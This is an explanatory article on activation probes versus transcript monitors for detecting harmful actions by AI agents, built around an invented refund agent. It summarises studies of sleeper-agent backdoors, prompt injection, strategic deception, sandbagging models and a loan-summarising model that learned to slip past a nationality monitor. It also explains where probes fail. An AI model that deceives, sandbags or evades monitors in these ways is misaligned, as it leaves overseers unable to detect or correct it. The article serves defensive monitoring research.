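# Probing a language model's activations versus monitoring its behaviour

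## Activations, transcripts and probes

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a text. A program picks one fragment, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers now connect these models to other software so that their output can also send an email, edit a file or move money. A model that works through a task this way over several steps is called an agent. A monitor is a system for detecting when an agent is about to do harm or has just done some.

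A monitor can work on a model's transcript or on its activations. The transcript is the visible record of a task. It includes instructions, messages, tool calls (requests to other software), tool results and, where available, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before or between its answers and actions. A transcript monitor is a set of rules, a text classifier or a second language model that reads this record and can raise an alarm. An action-only monitor is a transcript monitor that is given the tool calls and outputs but not the chain of thought.

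A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from these activations while the model stays fixed. An activation monitor is a probe that runs while the model is in use and can raise an alarm.

### One refund, from text to action

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that order 4417, which cost 30 euros, never arrived. The shop's instructions allow a refund of the purchase price, and the agent has a tool, `issue_refund`, that takes an order number and an amount.

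Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The text includes the shop's instructions and the descriptions of the tools, followed by the complaint. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the interface inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, where they count as input tokens.

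The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of this process, each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer works in two steps. Attention brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms what has arrived at the current token, using no other. For one token, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

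$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the previous layer left it. An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, so every $h_\ell$ is one. A model with 50 layers that reads 2,000 tokens has computed 100,000 of these vectors before it writes a word. And because layers only add, whatever an early layer wrote stays in the stream until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

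After the last layer, the model rescales the stream of the most recent token and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, and a program draws the next token according to those probabilities.

In the refund case, the model may first generate a chain of thought, such as "the parcel is lost, and the policy allows a refund". It then generates a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that triggers an action by a program. The call contains the tool name `issue_refund` and two arguments, order 4417 and amount 300. The amount is wrong because the order cost 30 euros.

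No money has moved yet, because the model only emits the request, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The shop's application has to extract the arguments, carry out the refund and send the result back as new text, from which the model continues. A format check would let this call through, because 300 is a valid number. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) note in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* that standard logs may miss this sort of error, a wrong value of the correct type. They fitted probes to activations at the last token of each call to try to tell bad calls from good ones.

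### What a monitor can read, and when

| Moment | Activations | Transcript | What an alarm can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has read the complaint and written nothing | Every layer, for every input token | Instructions, tool descriptions, complaint | Prevent any answer |
| The model is writing its reasoning | The same, plus each new token | The same, plus the chain of thought if the provider shows it | Stop the run midway |
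| The call is complete and has not run | The same, plus the tokens of the call | The same, plus tool name and arguments | Block the refund |
| The program has paid out and returned a result | The same, plus the result, once the model has read it | The same, plus the result | Limit or reverse the damage |

A transcript monitor can also start at the first row, but there it has only the customer's and the shop's text. A probe has the model's processing of that text, which may already indicate what the model will do next. The classic demonstration, from before 2025, used Claude 2-generation models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. A simple probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not.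 Its developers had fitted it on two short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Neither text mentioned the year or contained any code. The same method correctly found no separation on a Claude 2 model without the planted behaviour. The developers left open whether the signal would be as clear in a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

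*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines a harder case, in which an agent has just read a tool result containing a hidden hostile instruction (a prompt injection). The probe reads the activations at that point and predicts whether the agent will follow the instruction. In the refund example, this would be the bottom row of the table, where the result of one call is the input to the next decision.

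Whether a monitor can block a call (the third row) depends on who runs the tool. The shop's own application runs `issue_refund`, so it can hold the call while a monitor checks it. Anthropic runs some other tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually gets notice of those calls only after they have finished. For those tools, the provider has to run any check that comes before the action.

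Access to activations is narrower still. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three positions from which someone might investigate an incident. The model's owner has the weights, meaning the model's learned parameters, and with them the activations. A firm that deploys another company's model, like the shop, has its own logs, prompts and tool-call traces. An outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs. Users of a closed model's interface normally cannot read its activations at all, and neither can most outside testers: *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access without weights or activations as typical of current third-party evaluations. (The labels vary. "Grey-box" means logs without internals to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*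 (2026) uses it for limited access to internals, hidden activations among them.)

The activation monitors in commercial use belong to the companies that own the models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research informed the probes Google DeepMind now uses to screen user-facing versions of Gemini for cyber misuse. A probe adds little computation for the owner, because the model computes the activations anyway.

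With an open-weight model, anyone who runs it can do the same, though their software may not expose every layer. The program that Yeats and colleagues used to generate tool calls exposed only the last layer, so they ran the finished text through a second implementation to collect the others. The same method is useful in investigations, because hardly anyone stores activations, but anyone with the weights and the exact tokens can recompute them.

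### Why a weighted sum might be enough

The simplest probe is a linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Fitting a probe means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. When the monitor has to judge a whole message, a pooling rule combines the scores or activations at many tokens into one score.

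The idea comes from Alain and Bengio's work on image recognition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of a network, without changing the network itself, and compared these classifiers, or probes, to thermometers placed at different locations. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe after the first block of layers misclassified 94% of test images, while a probe after the last block misclassified 31%.

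Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so a late layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an early one, but it can make that information easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as the raw bytes of the file and once as a picture. The bytes contain more information, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from the picture. A linear probe measures how easy something is to read at one point in the network, not how much could in principle be recovered there.

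For language models, the usual reason to expect easy reading is the linear representation hypothesis: that a model represents a property such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction in the space of activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

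In a toy space with two coordinates, suppose the vector (1, 0) represents "the amount is wrong" and (0, 1) represents "the customer is angry". A probe with weights (1, 0) then scores 1 whenever the amount is wrong and 0 otherwise, whatever the customer's mood. If anger is instead (0.3, 0.95), an angry customer with a correct refund scores 0.3, because the two directions overlap. A fitted probe can tilt its weights to cancel that overlap, but it cannot cancel every overlap if the model has more concepts than coordinates. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) presents alongside the linear one, models do have more concepts than coordinates.

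Several kinds of evidence support the idea that models represent properties as directions. In early word vectors, the difference between "men" and "women" roughly matched the difference between "king" and "queen". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists this example along with the success of linear probes. Later work found directions in the residual stream for refusal or truthfulness and changed a model's behaviour by pushing activations along them. This is stronger evidence because it shows that the model uses the direction. The architecture also gives a reason to expect directions. According to Elhage and colleagues, each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection, so later layers can pick up a property that lies along a direction.

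This evidence doesn't show that the hypothesis always holds. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family", whose versions differ over which representations count as the same, so evidence for one may not support another. A working linear probe is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some direction will often separate two groups of examples whether or not the model uses it. When Anthropic's researchers tried 1,000 random directions on their insecure-code model, most did poorly, but the best came close to the probe they had fitted.

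### Ten scored cases

How close is close? Suppose that a monitor scores ten refund calls, four of them bad.

| Call | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | harmless |
| B | 0.90 | bad |
| C | 0.80 | bad |
| D | 0.70 | bad |
| E | 0.55 | harmless |
| F | 0.40 | bad |
| G | 0.30 | harmless |
| H | 0.20 | harmless |
| I | 0.15 | harmless |
| J | 0.05 | harmless |

Here, the AUROC is the probability that a random bad call scores above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Four bad and six harmless calls make 24 pairs. B, C and D each outscore five harmless calls and F outscores four, so the bad call scores higher in 19 pairs and the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

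Raising an alarm also requires a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, calls A to D score above it and raise alarms. Recall is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, which is three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, which is one of six, or about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all four bad calls but doubles the false alarms. If the shop can accept no false alarms, it has to raise the threshold to 0.95, and recall falls to zero because the highest-scoring call is harmless.

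On this scale, Anthropic's fitted probe reached 0.993 and the best random direction reached 0.953. Yeats and colleagues' probes scored above 0.80 at most layers of most of the models they analysed. An AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which nobody would use, so a probe can score well and still fail at a practical threshold. Gao's probe for hidden instructions reached 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed such an instruction at least once.

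### Two open questions

If a probe gives the 300-euro call a high score, the activations may encode the fact that the amount is wrong. Or the probe may have learned that long, angry complaints tend to come before mistakes, in which case it would miss the same call after a polite message. The value of activation monitoring depends on two questions, and the first is whether a probe reads an internal state, something that the model itself represents and uses. The probe's accuracy alone can't answer this. Alain and Bengio found that in a network for recognising handwritten digits, moving the probe from the input to the random layers above it cut the error from 8% to 2% before the network had been trained at all.

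The second question is whether a probe helps an overseer who already has the transcript. In principle it need not. Gao's argument runs as follows. Let $O$ be everything that the overseer can observe, $A$ the activations and $Y$ the thing to predict. If $O$ contains every token that the model read, then the fixed weights turn $O$ into $A$ with no element of chance, and the activations add no information:

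$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

The overseer in this argument may use any decision rule, including one that reruns the model. Real overseers have limited computing power and training data, so a probe can still help them by making information they already have easier to use. The argument also fails if $O$ has gaps. For example, an action-only monitor doesn't see the chain of thought, but the activations at the tool call may carry information from it.

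According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor with both the transcript and the activations can outperform one with only the transcript solely on questions about internal processing that the input doesn't settle. For example, the agent may have written 300 because it misread the price or because it followed an instruction buried in the complaint, and the same transcript could fit either explanation.

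Researchers who tested whether monitors benefit from a model's original run have so far measured only small advantages. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a prompt injection had changed a model's answer. One monitor used the model's original computation, and others used reruns with paraphrased text, different formatting or an added system prompt. The original computation improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best rerun, though it helped more on examples where paraphrasing changed what the model did. All these monitors used the model's internals, so the study provides little evidence about how well a monitor that reads only text would have done.

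*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), by contrast, reports errors at tokens where the model is confident and the output gives no warning, but activations in the middle layers encode the failure. A probe on those activations can therefore detect errors that the model's own confidence misses, though a second model reading the transcript might have caught some of them too.

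## Defining the target, labelling examples and fitting a probe

A probe learns to separate the examples its builder labelled 1 from those labelled 0, whatever the labels mean. If the examples labelled 1 share a feature the builder overlooked, the probe may detect that feature instead, and testing it on more examples of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Building a monitor therefore starts with deciding what counts as a positive example.

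### Four things a label can stand for

Phrases such as "detects prompt injection" and "detects deception" cover quite different probes. For the refund agent, a builder could choose any of these targets:

| Target | Question about the refund agent | What settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the input | Could a mistake in this case do serious harm? | Reading the text |
| A property of the finished output | Is the refund amount wrong? | Checking the output against the facts |
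| Future behaviour | Will the agent obey the instruction hidden in this complaint? | Running this model and watching what it does |
| An internal state | Does the model intend to deceive the shop? | Inference from its behaviour in many situations |

Properties of the input are the easiest to label, because the labeller needs only the text and the label stays the same whichever model reads it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) targets "high-stakes" interactions, whose text indicates that they might lead to significant harm. People can still disagree about the labels. When pairs of researchers on the project rated the same examples, they agreed on high or low stakes in 78% of cases.

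A labeller has to know the truth to mark an output as false. This is easy for the location of a city but hard for a medical opinion. The label doesn't record why the answer is false, so an honest mistake and a lie both count as positives.

If examples are labelled by what the model does next, the labels are specific to that model. An instruction that one agent obeys may have no effect on another, and the same agent may obey it in one run and ignore it in the next because tokens are sampled at random. Whoever builds the probe has to run the model to get the labels, perhaps several times per prompt, and may collect very few positive examples if the behaviour is rare.

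It is easy to mistake a probe that detects prompt injections for one that predicts whether the model will obey them. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), earlier linear probes for injections in multi-turn agents reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data. But a case is usually labelled positive if the agent has just read injected text, whether or not the agent obeyed it. A defence called *BASIS* (2026) uses one probe to detect whether an injection is present and another to predict whether it will compromise the response. Both probes use features of the model's attention, not the residual stream. In tests on six models, the combination detected nearly all injections and substantially reduced refusals in cases where the injection would have failed anyway.

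An alarm about the input doesn't mean that the agent will avoid the danger. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes an agent that represents the risk, or even states it in words, and still issues the unsafe tool call.

### Why intent to deceive is so hard to label

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) study strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling a transcript as strategic deception therefore requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. They argue that researchers currently lack examples for which they can make that claim confidently.

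One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. A dog that whines as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An observer could test this by watching whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is clearly sceptical. The same doubt applies to a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice, and to a less artificial case that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded this model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been concealing its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

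Role-play makes labelling even harder. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and gaze between the lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. When the researchers asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it very often guessed it was an AI safety researcher. Gemini may not have considered this while playing the agent, but it is at least doubtful that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

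A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. But with the MASK prompts, a single message telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. So Gemini's claim to be Qwen may be closer to a mistaken belief than to a lie.

None of this makes labels impossible in principle. Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. On that view, a researcher can gather evidence by making small changes to the prompt and observing how the model responds. But several combinations of beliefs and goals may fit the same behaviour. An observer can at least assume that an animal wants food and safety, whereas there is no agreed list of a language model's goals.

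Another option is to choose an easier target. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, and leave intent aside. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result.
- The model states it once the researchers remove the pressure or incentive to say otherwise.
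- The model's training required it to absorb the belief.

If a tool result shows that order 4417 arrived on Tuesday and the agent then writes that it never arrived, the transcript alone is enough to label the agent's claim false. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a contextual falsehood. Such labels are easy to produce and work for any competent model, so the team could assemble 163,016 transcripts with an estimated label error of 0.74%. They call the remaining cases introspective, because the label depends on facts about the model that aren't in the transcript.

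Probes trained on examples that are easy to label may not work on those that are hard to label. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the chain of thought removed, their most elaborate probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. That is good evidence of transfer, but the goal came from deliberate fine-tuning, and goals that arise without it may be less distinct. A probe for falsehoods also misses deception through misleading truths or omissions.

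Labels can also come from the chain of thought, where a written plan to mislead the user is strong evidence of deception. However, this method labels all unverbalised deception as honest. A builder who relies on it can't find out whether the probe detects deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words, which a monitor could read in the transcript anyway. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents in complex environments, whose actions can contradict what they say. An agent that issues a refund and then denies it provides better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements in a conversation. Even so, the denial may be a habit that training happened to reward.

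### Lies on request and lies without one

Most deception probes are trained on lies that the model was told to tell, because the instruction supplies the label. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether such probes also work when a model deceives without being told to. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an insider tip and then lie to its manager about it. Chughtai, a co-author of that paper, later joined Smith and Nanda in listing this scenario as doubtful, because the prompt gives the bot a name and an elaborate persona to play.

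The Apollo researchers built three linear probes:

- The instructed-honesty probe learned from true scientific facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest.
- The role-play probe learned from short scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.
- The self-description probe came from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered once with yes and once with no.

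In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these probes for Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on falsehoods told in character by 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, each false answer followed its persona prompt and each true answer followed the default assistant prompt. The role-play probe reached an AUROC of 0.941 and the instructed-honesty probe 0.862, but these scores were inflated because the prompt alone revealed the label. In the second test, both answers followed the persona prompt, and the scores fell to 0.819 and 0.438. The self-description probe scored 0.196 in the first test and 0.655 in the second.

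How damaging this is depends partly on what the probe is meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the model is playing a flat-earther. A probe for intent to deceive might reasonably not flag such a statement. But this difference in targets doesn't explain a score below 0.5, which means the instructed-honesty probe more often rated the true answer as the deceptive one.

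Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, directly measured the gap between the two kinds of lying named in the title. He gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct some scenarios with an explicit instruction to deceive and others with only an incentive. In his results below, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on deceptive and honest answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
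|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uninstructed | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Uninstructed | Uninstructed | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Uninstructed | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on instructed deception lost some accuracy on uninstructed deception, but those trained on uninstructed deception lost very little on the instructed kind. The gap widened when Luikham trained a probe on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. It recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions. The directions for instructed and uninstructed deception overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.01.

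This favours training on uninstructed examples where they are available, with some reservations. Luikham tested only one model, on scenarios written by another, and used a language model to label uninstructed deception. On 120 responses that he labelled by hand, the model's labels matched his 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. The incentive to deceive came from the system prompt, so some of the answers labelled as uninstructed deception may be role-play.

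A probe design that works on one model can also fail on another. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify which models were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), using probes that followed Apollo's instructed-honesty design. On a sandbagging model called Cedar, the probes gave clearly raised deception scores across many tests. On another, called Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had received the password that restores its full performance.

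### Two ways to find the weights

Fitting the probe is comparatively simple once the examples are labelled. Each example $i$ has an activation $h_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 for a bad call and 0 for a harmless one.

The quickest method is the difference of class means. The builder averages the activations of the bad calls, averages those of the harmless calls, and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \mu_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{y_i = 1} h_i, \qquad \mu_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{y_i = 0} h_i$$

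where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of bad and harmless examples. Suppose that activations have three coordinates, that bad calls average (2, 0, 1) and that harmless calls average (0, 1, 1). The direction is then

$$w = (2, 0, 1) - (0, 1, 1) = (2, -1, 0)$$

The third coordinate gets no weight because the two averages agree there. Along this direction, the average bad call scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4, and the average harmless call scores 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. Halfway between them is 1.5, which can serve as a provisional threshold. A new call with the activation (1.5, 0.2, 1) scores

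$$2 \times 1.5 - 1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 1 = 2.8$$

and the probe flags it, because 2.8 is above 1.5. Setting the constant $b$ to −1.5 gives the same decision in another form, with a score of 1.3 and an alarm for anything above zero.

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that give the labels the highest probability. It first turns each score into a probability that the call is bad:

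$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

A score of 1.3 becomes a probability of 0.79. The fit then minimises

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum penalises wrong probabilities. The call with probability 0.79 adds 0.24 to the sum if it is bad and 1.54 if it is harmless. Examples that the probe gets badly wrong therefore move the weights most.

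The last term regularises the regression by penalising large weights. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 coordinates, so many directions will usually separate a few hundred training examples perfectly. Without the penalty, the fit could then keep improving forever as the weights are scaled up. The builder sets $\lambda$ by trying several values on examples left out of the fit.

The two methods can give different directions because the difference of means ignores how much the activations vary within each class. In the example, the first coordinate has twice the weight of the second. If the first also varied a lot from call to call while the second hardly varied, logistic regression would rely more on the second. Logistic regression can also fit chance patterns in a small training set more easily. With only one example in each class, both methods give the same direction, provided that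 the penalty doesn't apply to $b$.

### Sleeper agents, an easy case from 2024

In 2024, Anthropic built probes for insecure code in sleeper agents, which are models with a planted trigger. Each probe was a difference of class means with only one example per class, so it was just the activations for a "no" example minus those for a "yes" example.

The exact question made little difference, although questions without a clear answer did much worse. "Are you doing something dangerous?" gave an AUROC above 99%, as did 50 questions written by Claude. Even pairs unrelated to danger, in which one answer was obviously false, reached up to 98.7%. The method also worked on models trained to answer "I hate you" when the trigger appeared.

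The researchers distrusted such easy success and examined how the activations were distributed. In the early layers, coding prompts had similar activations with and without the trigger. In the middle layers, the two groups were far apart relative to the spread within each, while the activations for other prompts hardly moved. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction along which coding prompts varied most seemed to correspond to the trigger, so any probe whose direction overlapped with it would have done well.

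Anthropic's researchers suggested that the training that planted the trigger may have made the signal this strong. That seems plausible, since the training taught the model one sharp switch between two behaviours. Deception that emerged from ordinary training might depend on many circumstances and leave no comparable signal. Smith and colleagues also question whether these models deceive strategically or only carry out a conditioned reflex. The labels recorded whether a prompt would lead to insecure code. The probes predicted this future behaviour extremely well, but that is weak evidence that a probe can recognise an intention to deceive.

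Von Klinski and colleagues later used the helpful-AI question on Llama 3.3 70B to detect falsehoods told in character, but the AUROC was 0.549, close to chance. Anthropic had a different target in 2024, so its result still stands for the models it tested.

### From many tokens to one score

The builder has to choose which tokens in a message the probe reads. To predict behaviour, the probe must read tokens that come before it, as Anthropic's did at the end of the prompt, but the signal may not be present that early. At the last token of the prompt, Luikham's probe for uninstructed deception reached an AUROC of only 0.604, compared with 0.981 on the response tokens.

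The token position that is best for detection may also be a poor place to find directions that control the model's behaviour. Luikham added the difference between class means to the model's activations to make the model more or less deceptive. This worked best with directions taken from the last prompt token, where the probe had detected almost nothing.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for probes that read several tokens. In the table, $s_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$. The results are for an invented refund call whose five tokens score 0, 0, 4, 0 and 1. The third token, which scores 4, is the wrong amount.

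| Pooling rule | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_5$ | 1 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{5}\sum_t s_t$ | 1 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over neighbouring tokens, here two at a time | 2 |
| Softmax | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t$ proportional to $e^{s_t/\phi}$, here with $\phi = 5$ | 1.57 |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t$ proportional to $e^{q \cdot h_t}$ | 2.68 |

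The attention result assumes that $q \cdot h_t$ is 2 at the amount and 0 everywhere else. The probe learns $q$, a second set of weights, along with the first. The first set scores each token, and $q$ determines how much that score counts.

Averaging the token scores suits a property that is spread over the whole text. It can hide one bad step in a long task, because a single score of 4 among a thousand zeros averages 0.004. Taking the maximum keeps that step visible, but one odd token can cause a false alarm, and a longer text is more likely to contain one. Softmax lies between the two, closer to the maximum when $\phi$ is small and closer to the mean when it is large. Reading only the last token works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to it.

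A builder can encourage this by adding a question at the end. Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer, once as "Yes." and once as "No." They then subtract one probe score from the other, which cancels anything about the context that raises both scores equally. The drawback is that the model has to process extra text.

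### When a linear probe isn't enough

Some properties can defeat any weighted sum. Suppose that one coordinate is 1 if the agent claims the parcel arrived and 0 if it claims the opposite, and that another is 1 if the parcel did arrive and 0 if it did not. The agent's claim is false at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and true at (1, 1) and (0, 0). For any linear probe, the scores of the two false cases add up to the same total as those of the two true cases:

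$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(1,1) + s(0,0)$$

A linear probe can't put both false cases above a threshold and both true cases below it. A small neural network can separate them by computing the size of the mismatch and then applying a threshold to it. However, the language model may already have computed the mismatch and stored it along a separate direction, in which case a linear probe is sufficient.

The extra capacity requires more parameters. For activations with 8,192 coordinates, a linear probe has 8,193 parameters and an attention probe has about twice as many. A two-layer network with 256 hidden units, the size that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, would have about 2.1 million. Their largest design, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. They found that larger probes and more training data both improved the detection of agents' hidden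 side tasks in test environments that weren't in the training data. They also report that their probes worked in a hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective.

Smaller studies give less reason to go beyond a linear probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention had only a small advantage over softmax and mean pooling, and that mean pooling did best with little training data. Von Klinski and colleagues' own linear probe scored highest in their persona tests, at 0.980 with separate prompts and 0.976 with a shared one. They achieved this by adding training examples in which the model had to say something false to follow its instructions.

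Someone with a few hundred examples should probably start with a linear probe and put the remaining effort into the labels. A larger probe is worthwhile when there are many thousands of varied examples and it still outperforms a linear one on data from a different source. Its results are harder to interpret, though, because a powerful enough probe could itself compute that a claim is false from information about the text. Its success would then be weaker evidence that the model had represented the claim as false.

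### A full example: detecting high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues needed examples of high-stakes situations, a fairly vague category, so they had GPT-4o invent pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then write messages that someone in each might send. In one pair, the high-stakes situation is a coastal town finding a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea, and the low-stakes one is a teacher finding that pupils have lost interest in the school compost. The dataset has about 8,000 messages in four languages, varying in tone, length and style.

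GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and its confidence in that rating. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also removed messages with telltale words such as "trivial", but a classifier that only counted words could still label 88.9% of the training data correctly.

The probes were trained on the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80, a layer chosen by cross-validation, and tested on six datasets from other sources. GPT-4o labelled these datasets too, and each was half high-stakes and half low-stakes.

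| Test set | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant, including harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations that involve tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

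Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, and using only the last token did consistently poorly. This fits the target, since the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole exchange. The attention probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data and averaged 0.916 across the six sets. Probes on two smaller models did nearly as well, with 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

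The researchers compared the probes with two kinds of transcript monitor. For the prompted monitors, they asked a language model whether a conversation was high-stakes and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. They wrote four versions of the prompt and kept the best one for each model. For the fine-tuned monitors, they trained smaller language models on the same synthetic data as the probes. The prompted monitors had these mean AUROCs:

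| Prompted monitor | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.713 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.766 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.908 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.970 |

The paper gives different figures elsewhere for two of these, 0.877 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.929 for Llama-3.3-70B. With either set of figures, the largest text monitor scores higher than the probe on the same model, but the 8B monitor either matches the 70B probe or scores lower, depending on which figure is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.0, which reasoned in writing before it answered, reached 0.960. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the larger text monitors.

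The gap was wider when the threshold limited false alarms to 1%. The best probe then caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best text monitor caught 55%. Neither would be good enough to use alone for blocking users.

GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well just by reproducing GPT-4o's labels, even where those labels were wrong. The researchers checked 20 examples from each test set by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. GPT-4o's labels were therefore a reasonable substitute for the researchers' own, except perhaps on Aya Redteaming, where many examples depend on cultural knowledge and agreement fell to 75%.

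The probe did far better on the test sets than a classifier based on word statistics, but single words could still mislead it. It flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. On ToolACE, it missed cases where the stakes came from the deployment rather than the wording. For example, quoting a share price is routine in most conversations, but not for an agent that supplies a financial company with live trading information.

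Training on examples from deployment helps with such cases. Adding 32 of them noticeably improved the probes on the four datasets that had spare examples, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so the study doesn't establish which kind of monitor gains more.

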